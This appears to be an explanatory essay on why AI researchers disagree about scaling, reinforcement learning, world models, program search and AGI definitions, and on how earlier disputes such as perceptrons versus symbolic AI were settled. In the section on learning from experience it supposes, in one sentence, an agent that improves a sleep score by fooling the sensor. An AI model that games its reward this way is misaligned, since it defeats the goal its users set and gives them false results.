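# Disagreement among AI researchers about research directions and the difficulty of AI problems

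## What do AI researchers disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or driving a car. Since the field was young, researchers have disagreed about how to build such machines and how much work remains. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a program loosely modelled on the brain, which learned by changing the strength of the connections between its units. By 1971 most of the field preferred to write out human knowledge as explicit rules. The leading AI systems of 2026 are much closer to Rosenblatt's idea. Researchers now disagree about whether systems of this kind will ever match people in all areas, or whether that will require a new invention.

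Each side of that argument favours certain research directions. A research direction is a line of work that a person or organisation funds or pursues, such as making language models larger.

### The basic terms

Most of the current argument is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on specific tasks.

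After researchers introduced a type of network called the transformer in 2017, developers found that they could improve models by making them bigger. Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data or parameters with broadly the same method. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication *Transformer*, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But some of the field's best-known figures still think scaling is a dead end on the way to human-level AI.

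Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a reward if the result is good, and becomes more likely to do the same again. The term can mislead newcomers because developers use reinforcement learning as a later stage in training LLMs, while some researchers want to use it to replace LLMs with systems that learn from their own experience and need no human writing.

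A world model is a learned internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. A robot with a good one could predict, before touching a cup, that pushing it would tip it over. Meta built a world model called V-JEPA 2, and Transformer describes a robot that used it to move objects the robot had never seen. For now, planning with world models works only on fairly short, specific tasks. Researchers also dispute how much of a world model LLMs already have, since predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about what the text describes.

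Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but no definition is generally accepted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked it. One definition, from OpenAI's charter, concerns "most economically valuable work". Another compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning and memory, and gives it a percentage score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A more demanding definition requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every mental task.

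Surveys need more precise wording, and one well-known series uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The fuller wording, given in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI would therefore exist once someone could build such machines, even if no employer adopted them.

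Sarma and colleagues explain HLMI using a phrase from a different survey: systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

Alignment is the research problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. As with AGI, people disagree about how hard it is and how best to approach it.

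Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper that helped start the present era of neural networks and later co-founded OpenAI, described his own taste to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He looks for simple, beautiful ideas that take the right inspiration from the brain. He holds on to such an idea even when an experiment goes against it, because the experiment may have failed through a bug in the code. This is a sensible reason to persist, though a researcher could also use it to justify persisting with a bad idea.

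### Four questions that people confuse

"Are LLMs the path to AGI?" sounds like one question. People who argue about it are often answering different ones:

- Which approach will work? Larger LLMs might be enough, or AGI might need a different design or a different way of learning.
- How hard is the problem? This is a matter of how much researchers still have to discover and build.
- When will a given capability arrive? The date depends on the difficulty, and also on how many people work on the problem and how much computing power they have.
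- What should people do about it? A company has to decide what to fund and what to release, and a government has to decide what to regulate.

A researcher's answer to one of these questions often doesn't predict their answer to another. In his interview with Patel, for example, Sutskever accepted Patel's summary of his view, which was that companies pursuing the current approach will keep earning revenue but will not build a system that learns as a human does. Yet he doesn't think AGI is very far away. He said in the same interview that a system that learns as well as a human would exist in "5 to 20" years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He expects somebody to find the missing ideas, and he founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, to look for them.

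Others share his doubt about scaling and give later dates. Sarma and colleagues group together everyone who thinks that AGI will build on today's neural networks but needs significant work beyond scaling. Members of this group disagree about how hard it will be to find what is missing. Some expect AGI in the 2030s, and others think it could take until the 2050s or longer.

The ability to learn from limited experience is one thing current AI systems may lack. A writer for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving before taking a driving test in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. There is little doubt about the size of that gap, but its size doesn't show how hard it will be to close. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis guessed that AGI would take "one or two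 more breakthroughs". Fortune (2026) reported that he also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's.

Dates cause further confusion because people forecast different events. Computer scientists usually predict when a capable system will first exist, perhaps inside one company. Economists tend to predict when such systems will change wages or output. If one person says "AGI by 2030" and another says "no major labor impact until 2045", both could be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

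People who agree on the science can still disagree about what to do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta after years of arguing that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) agrees that larger LLMs will not lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But it supports Meta's strategy and recommends that the company get very good at scaling LLMs, because every large technology company now needs competitive ones. The article goes too far in calling LeCun's view more or less a consensus, since Sarma and colleagues describe whether scaling is enough as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

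### Who chooses the directions

The opinions about LLMs that matter most for research are those of people who can redirect computing power, money or staff.

In an AI company, the chief scientist and the head of the laboratory have the most say over which large projects go ahead. Team leads divide up their teams' computing power and working time. Outside the company, investors and public funders choose which ideas get money, and founders can start a new company around an idea that their old employer would not back. Individual researchers have less power, but a good researcher can move skill from one project to another by changing employer.

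LeCun has been in several of these positions. *Learning Abstractions*, by LeCun and Manyika, lists him as former chief AI scientist for Meta's research group FAIR and current executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a start-up that works on world models. He now pursues his disagreement with Meta through a separate organisation with its own staff.

In a larger reshuffle at Google in August 2026, Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The change followed model delays and a string of departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of frontier research and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Noam Shazeer, a senior engineering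 executive, had left for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division* (2026).

Jeff Dean also left Google, after 27 years, to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. They want to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google will be a founding investor and cloud partner, according to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

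Such moves don't always reflect a view on a scientific question. Hassabis said that he wanted time for long-term strategy. When Patel asked Sutskever why his co-founder had left for Meta if the company's research was going so well, Sutskever's answer was partly about money. Meta had offered to buy the company, which was then raising funds at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder "in some sense said yes" and received a good deal of cash.

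Spending is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues treat this kind of investment as an implicit forecast that AI will become far more capable, but add that a company may also spend because it fears the consequences of a competitor getting there first. Whatever the companies' motives, a research direction that few of them believe in may never get enough computing power for a fair test.

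### Facts, definitions and values

AI researchers can disagree about facts, the meaning of a word, or what matters. More evidence will settle only the disagreements about facts.

Whether scaling is enough for AGI is a factual question if both sides mean the same thing by AGI. Supporters point to scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and which have held as those resources grew by several orders of magnitude. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replies that these laws are only empirical observations and not "a property of the universe", as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports.

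A model with smaller prediction errors may still fail on problems unlike anything in its training. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest watching how models perform once a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Good results on really new tasks would strengthen the case for scaling, while continued brittleness would strengthen the case for a different design. Such a test is hard to write because nobody has a reliable way to tell real generalisation from a clever blend of remembered examples.

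Researchers also disagree about whether AGI is already here. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser (2026) asked several researchers for their views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that AGI came with the first language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who helped to start AGI research as a field, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. The two could agree on every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether AGI is here, because Agüera y Arcas is considering the range of things a system can do, while Bach is considering how efficiently it learns.

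Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has also said that AGI exists. By this he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, which makes his claim much less startling.

One person's standard for AGI can also change over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He now says they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

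Some disagreements are about both definitions and facts. In December 2025 LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is specialised, citing people's weakness at chess as evidence. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that a brain of limited size has to specialise to some extent, but that its design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. But LeCun also said that language models will not lead to AGI in a year or two, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, and that prediction would still need to be tested even if the two agreed on a definition.

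People who accept the same definitions and the same forecast can still disagree about values. Suppose a government official and a venture capitalist both expect a new model to help companies write better software and to help criminals break into computers. The official may want to delay its release and the investor may want to go ahead, because they weigh security and innovation differently. Sarma and colleagues use the same pair to explain why people who share a forecast may make different decisions. They also mention constraints, which are easy to mistake for values. A laboratory head and a research funder might want the same outcome but choose differently because one of them can act much faster than the other.

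## Which approaches do research leaders back today, and why?

Few people who run AI laboratories want to abandon neural networks. They disagree about what today's systems lack. OpenAI and Anthropic are relying mainly on larger LLMs and more reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks the field will also need a few new inventions. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun each want to change how systems learn. The reinforcement-learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver want systems to learn mainly from their own experience. François Chollet and Gary Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit programs and rules. These views overlap a good deal, and Google DeepMind is working on nearly all of these approaches.

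### More scaling and more reinforcement learning

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers it settled that text models will lead to AGI. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes him as saying "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just abandoned video generation, and Brockman said the company didn't have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

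The method has two main stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that a short formula described their prediction error:

error ≈ E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the middle term by a little more than half. Scaling cannot remove E, which represents the part of human writing that nobody could predict. The gains get smaller, but a company can estimate them before it spends the money. Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies love scaling for this reason.

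In the second stage, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. It may take thousands of steps before it submits a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the training program applies that single score to every step that led to it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a method that compares each attempt at a problem with the average of the model's attempts at it. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The method subtracts this average from each score, so a right attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, and then rescales these numbers. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing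 from the problem.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview that computing power, plenty of varied data and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement matter much more than clever techniques. He has held roughly this view since 2017. He gave a 90% chance that this approach would produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within ten years.

The best evidence for the current approach to building LLMs is that it keeps working. LLMs can now carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, according to the publication Transformer, but they are still often unreliable at multi-step work.

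Sutskever's main objection is that models do much better on tests than in ordinary use. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He suspects that companies cause some of this gap, because their staff draw on the tests they want the next model to do well on when they choose problems for reinforcement learning.

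One possible reply is to train on a much wider range of problems. Amodei compares reinforcement learning today with early pre-training, when models trained on a narrow set of texts generalised poorly and models trained on much of the internet did far better. The comparison is reasonable, but the internet's text already existed, whereas people have to build reinforcement-learning problems and ways to grade the answers. This is much harder to do for good management than for algebra.

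Even if scaled LLMs lack something important, they might still be enough, because they could automate the research that finds it. An AI system would write the code for an experiment, run it, interpret the result and use what it learned to train a better system, which would do the next round faster. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

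This depends on how much of the research process AI can speed up. If programming takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half, making the programming ten times faster still leaves the project taking 55% as long as before. To get a much larger gain, AI would also have to choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

Informed people disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is to produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, though by less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at around 20% and more than 50%, respectively. Both thought that even the lower figure called for serious planning.

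### Scaling and a few inventions

Hassabis also expects further gains from scaling, and his "one or two more breakthroughs" would come in addition to those gains. In public remarks in early 2026, he named several abilities that current systems lack, including continual learning, which means learning that continues after a system is released. Developers normally freeze an LLM's parameters at the end of training, so the model can read a note about an earlier mistake, but the mistake doesn't change the model itself. He also mentioned long-term planning, as well as consistency, since a model that wins medals at mathematics olympiads can still get an easy sum wrong.

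Google DeepMind has often made progress by combining neural networks with other methods. AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is an example. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. Gemini suggests changes to the starting program, the scoring program tests each version, and AlphaEvolve gives the best ones back to Gemini for another round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

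AlphaEvolve's result was a real discovery by an LLM with fairly simple software around it. But AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score every attempt, which most research problems don't have. The result also fits the OpenAI and Anthropic view quite well, since better versions of Gemini should suggest better changes.

"A few breakthroughs" is a vague forecast because people can argue afterwards about what counted as one. For example, they could disagree about whether teaching LLMs to reason at length before answering was a breakthrough or just more reinforcement learning. Hassabis's list of missing abilities makes his view easier to check.

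Amodei has questioned whether continual learning is necessary. Models can now take in text as long as several long books at once, so an assistant could perhaps read everything it needs about an employer at the start of each task. Sutskever's view is closer to Hassabis's. He told Patel that people know very little compared with an LLM and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who doesn't yet know any profession but could quickly learn one.

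### A new principle of learning

Sutskever thinks today's methods will go "some distance and then peter out". He doesn't believe that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His reason is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to something new.

He explained this by comparing two hypothetical students who want to do well in programming competitions. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so.

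Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a common argument is that it may be unfair to compare a child with a network that starts from nothing. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, and thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But people also learn algebra and programming reliably from little data, and our distant ancestors did neither. He concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

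This argument is not decisive, because mathematics may use older abilities that evolution did shape, such as a sense of space and quantity. Sutskever himself also said that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make human learning harder to match.

In his interview, Sutskever said he expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient. They estimate how well a task is going before it is over. A chess player who loses a piece knows something has gone wrong without waiting for the end of the game. Similarly, a model that had spent a thousand steps on a hopeless proof could learn from the mistake as soon as the value function detected it. Sutskever doesn't think value functions are the missing principle, because a developer could get the same results without them, only more slowly.

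Sutskever has an idea of what the principle is, but he won't discuss it publicly. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has not disclosed how its system is designed or trained, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. Xataka argues that Nvidia would not have invested $5 billion in SSI in July 2026 without being reasonably sure that the work would produce results. The investment is weak evidence of that, since Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close. If SSI's first product is a language model, Sutskever's alternative may have more in common with existing systems than the phrase "age of research" suggests.

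Outsiders can't yet judge Sutskever's solution, though they can judge his diagnosis. He argues that new ideas don't need the largest computers, and points out that no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed.

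### World models that predict abstractions

LeCun agrees that people learn far more efficiently than LLMs, but he attributes more of the gap to LLMs' reliance on text. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he acknowledged that these models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well. But he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

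LeCun often supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes, which is similar to the amount of text used to train a large LLM. This figure overstates how much information the child receives, because one moment of a child's day is usually very like the next. Sutskever similarly told Patel that a five-year-old, who spends most of the time at home, sees little variety.

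LeCun's technical proposal is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which is easiest to understand by starting with LLMs. An LLM has a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 words and pieces of words, and it gives each one a probability of coming next. Nobody could list every possible next frame of a video. A model can be trained to predict the colour of each pixel instead, but much of its capacity will then go to details such as the movement of leaves, which are impossible to predict and rarely matter.

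A JEPA system predicts a summary of the missing part instead. With video, each round of training has four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part of a clip into a list of numbers. This list is called an embedding or representation.
2. A second encoder does the same with the part that the first one cannot see.
3. A predictor network uses the first list to guess the second.
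4. The training program measures the distance between the guess and the real list, then adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make it smaller.

The system never has to redraw the missing pixels, so the encoders can leave out the exact position of each leaf if it doesn't help with prediction.

The encoders could give the same list of numbers for every clip, and the predictor would then always be right without having learned anything. Researchers call this collapse. Meta's V-JEPA models avoid it by setting the second encoder's parameters to a slow running average of the first encoder's, rather than adjusting them directly. In practice, this is enough to keep the lists informative.

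The robot experiment in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for the approach. The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to predict how an action would change the scene.

The researchers gave the model a picture of the goal. The system generated many possible sequences of movements, predicted the representation each would lead to, and chose the sequence whose predicted representation was closest to that of the goal. The arm made the first movement, and then the system planned again. The researchers tried this with arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object.

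That is impressive for so little robot data, but the researchers had to supply pictures of intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks, and the camera's position affected the results. The experiment shows that watching video can help a robot plan short movements. This is still far from the broader hope, described by Transformer, that similar models could plan a product launch by breaking it into smaller and smaller steps.

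LeCun's critics also point out that LLMs have learned more about the physical world than he expected. In 2022 he said that text alone would not teach a model that a phone on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but chatbots were soon able to answer questions about such situations easily. A supporter of LeCun could rightly reply that describing a movement is different from carrying it out. But LLM developers also train their models on images and video, so his case now depends less on the limits of text and more on whether predicting abstractions is a better way to learn from the same material.

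### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that human data will not take AI much further in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. In their view, a system can learn what people already know by imitating them, but to go beyond that knowledge it has to try things and find out what happens.

When OpenAI and Anthropic train their LLMs with reinforcement learning, they usually use separate problems chosen by their staff. Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn from one long stream of experience, perhaps over years, as an animal does. Its rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.

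Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto developed one of the central methods, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward it can expect from its present situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − old V(s)]

Here r is the reward it has just received and s′ is the situation it is now in. The number γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, makes a move, and then estimates it at only 30%. There is no reward yet, so if γ is 1 and α is 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position from 0.60 to 0.57 without waiting for the game to end. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine appears to work in much the same way.

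The strongest evidence comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, and beat the best existing programs. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, which, together with another DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more.

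Chess and formal mathematics are unusually convenient, however. A computer can play millions of chess games in a day, and the rules determine who won. A medical agent would have to wait months for some results, and it couldn't safely try everything. Rewards are also easy to get wrong. An agent that tries to improve somebody's sleep score might find a way to fool the sensor. Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent could use people's feedback on the results to adjust which measurements it pursues. That may help, but it brings back some of the dependence on human judgement that they hoped to reduce.

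AlphaProof started with human proofs, so it could equally support the view that training should start with an LLM and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton disagrees with this view. In a September 2025 interview, he argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and has no goal in the world to check itself against.

### Programs and rules

Chollet believes intelligence is the ability to learn a new skill from little experience. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. He expects progress to come from systems that write a small program for each new problem.

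In the simplest kind of program search, a person gives the computer a set of basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill with blue". The computer tries combinations of these operations, runs each resulting program on the examples, and keeps one that gets every example right. A correct program is precise, and people can read and check it. But the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are 10 billion possible five-step programs.

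A neural network can make the search manageable by guessing which programs are worth trying. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle, checked them against the puzzle's examples, and solved about half of a public set of puzzles. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggested lines and points to add to a diagram, and a rule-based program worked out what followed from them. The combined system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems.

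Marcus has argued for many years for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as variables, rules and database entries. A neural network that has learned addition from short examples may fail with longer numbers because it has learned what sums usually look like, whereas the ordinary rule for addition works for numbers of any length.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, makes a milder case for symbolic methods in its report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) distinguishes plausible reasoning, at which LLMs are surprisingly good, from formal reasoning, which guarantees a correct conclusion if the starting assumptions are true. Engineers already use formal methods to check computer chips and communication protocols. A company that gives an AI agent control over something dangerous might want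 similar guarantees.

LLMs have weakened the stronger claim that neural networks cannot reason well by themselves. Newer reasoning models do much better on the original ARC puzzles than Greenblatt's system did, without anyone building a program search around them. Marcus replies that chatbots now often write and run computer code, which makes them partly neurosymbolic. He has a point, but the dispute is less interesting under that definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already building what he recommends.

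### What would count against each view?

At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, that AI systems would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Marcus could win the bet and still be wrong about symbols, since LLMs might take longer. Chollet says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. If an LLM reached that point without any kind of program search, his research direction would look unnecessary.

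In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. If they don't appear by then, Anthropic will have been wrong about speed, but not necessarily about the method. Measuring performance on really new tasks after far more expensive training runs, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, would test the method more directly. There would be reason to doubt the plan to automate research if AI wrote nearly all of a laboratory's code but new discoveries came no faster than before.

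As a test for AGI, Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. If a larger version of today's LLMs passed with no new invention, that would also be evidence against his own forecast. We would learn less from a failure, because almost every physicist of the time would have failed too.

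Sutskever would be harder to prove wrong. If the current approach stalls, he expects the companies' models to look very similar to each other. He expects high sales even then, so they wouldn't refute him. Better evidence against him would be LLMs that needed fewer and fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar skill purely because they were larger, but he didn't say how few would change his mind.

It would be hard for LeCun to explain a household robot built around an LLM that could clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen after a few hours of practice. It would also challenge Silver and Sutton's view if systems trained on human data kept outperforming those that learn from experience at tasks no human had mastered. Their essay doesn't propose a test of this kind.

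### How many researchers agree?

The most widely quoted figure comes from the survey that AAAI ran for its 2025 report. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Much of the press, including TechSpot, presented this as the opinion of 475 AI researchers.

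The survey had 475 respondents, but they could choose which themes to answer, so the 76% is probably a percentage of a smaller group. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar proportion answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a percentage of somewhere between 150 and 260 people, who had chosen to give their opinion on the subject.

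About 67% of all respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students, so the sample also did not represent the people who build frontier models. University researchers have less access to unreleased systems, but they have less of a financial stake in the answer.

A respondent could have chosen "unlikely" for the same reasons as Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton or Marcus, so the 76% cannot be treated as one group. Even someone who expected LLMs to automate AI research might have given that answer, if they thought the automated researchers would discover a new method. The question also covered all current approaches, although people often cite the result as if it were about LLMs alone.

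Other answers suggest what respondents would add. Among those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Among those who answered the questions on embodiment, three quarters agreed that it was important for the future of AI research. People who choose to answer questions about a subject are likely to care about it, so both figures probably overstate support in the field as a whole.

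AAAI published the report in March 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because LLMs couldn't handle long tasks would have more reason to reconsider than someone who objected that LLMs don't keep learning after training. Research leaders still disagree, as Brockman's and LeCun's statements show. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) presents proposals for future directions that a task force collected in roundtables with AAAI Fellows and other researchers in early 2025.

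An older survey suggests that researchers are poor judges of what their colleagues think. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 people, most of whom worked on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed how many others shared them. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The average guess was 47%, perhaps because supporters of scaling were publishing the most striking results. The survey took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the 17% doesn't describe current opinion, but people may well still assume that the most prominent view is the most common.

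O'Donovan and colleagues similarly worry that a few powerful voices dominate public debate. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take their survey and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% of respondents named a threat to humanity's existence and 5% named hype. The paper is about risks and worries, so it can't show which research direction the respondents would choose. The researchers also collected the answers in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

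## How were earlier disputes over approach settled?

AI researchers have argued about approach since the 1950s, and some of those arguments have ended. Three of the best documented were about whether systems should learn from examples or be designed largely by hand. Learning prevailed in all three, but only after about 20 to 50 years.

### Perceptrons against symbolic AI

Rosenblatt's perceptron had a "retina" of 400 light sensors. Each of its 512 association units combined signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units added up the results. Training changed only the strengths, or weights, of the connections to the output units. A theorem guaranteed that if any set of weights would sort the training patterns correctly, the machine would find one. According to Transformer, the New York Times called the perceptron "the embryo of an electronic computer" that would one day walk, talk and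 be conscious.

Supporters of symbolic AI, who wanted to program computers with explicit rules, thought this was nonsense. One of them was Marvin Minsky. He and Seymour Papert, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent years working out what perceptrons could not do, and published the results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

The simplest example is a task called exclusive-or (XOR). There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 only if exactly one input is 1. Suppose the inputs connect directly to an output unit with weights w₁ and w₂, and the unit fires if the total is greater than a threshold t. Then:

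- When both inputs are 0, the unit must stay off, so t cannot be less than 0.
- When only the first input is 1, the unit must fire, so w₁ > t.
- When only the second input is 1, it must also fire, so w₂ > t.
- When both are 1, it must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ cannot be greater than t.

But if w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t. The unit will therefore fire when both inputs are 1, and training cannot fix this.

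Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are 1. Each input feeds the output with a weight of 1, the hidden unit feeds it with a weight of −2, and the output fires if the total exceeds 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

Rosenblatt's association units could have handled a case with only two inputs, because a single unit could be connected to both. Minsky and Papert therefore proved the more general result that a machine can tell whether the number of active sensors is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to the whole retina. This requirement defeats the purpose of a machine that combines many small observations.

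They found a similar limit, a larger version of the XOR problem, in judging whether a figure is all in one piece. A broken figure can become whole if you redraw either its left end or its right end, but stay broken if you redraw both. If no association unit receives input from both ends, each change must raise the total above the threshold by itself. The two changes together raise it even further, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure as whole.

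Minsky and Papert's proofs are still correct, but they only cover networks with one layer of adjustable connections. For deeper networks, the two researchers offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but added that somebody might yet find a good way to train such networks.

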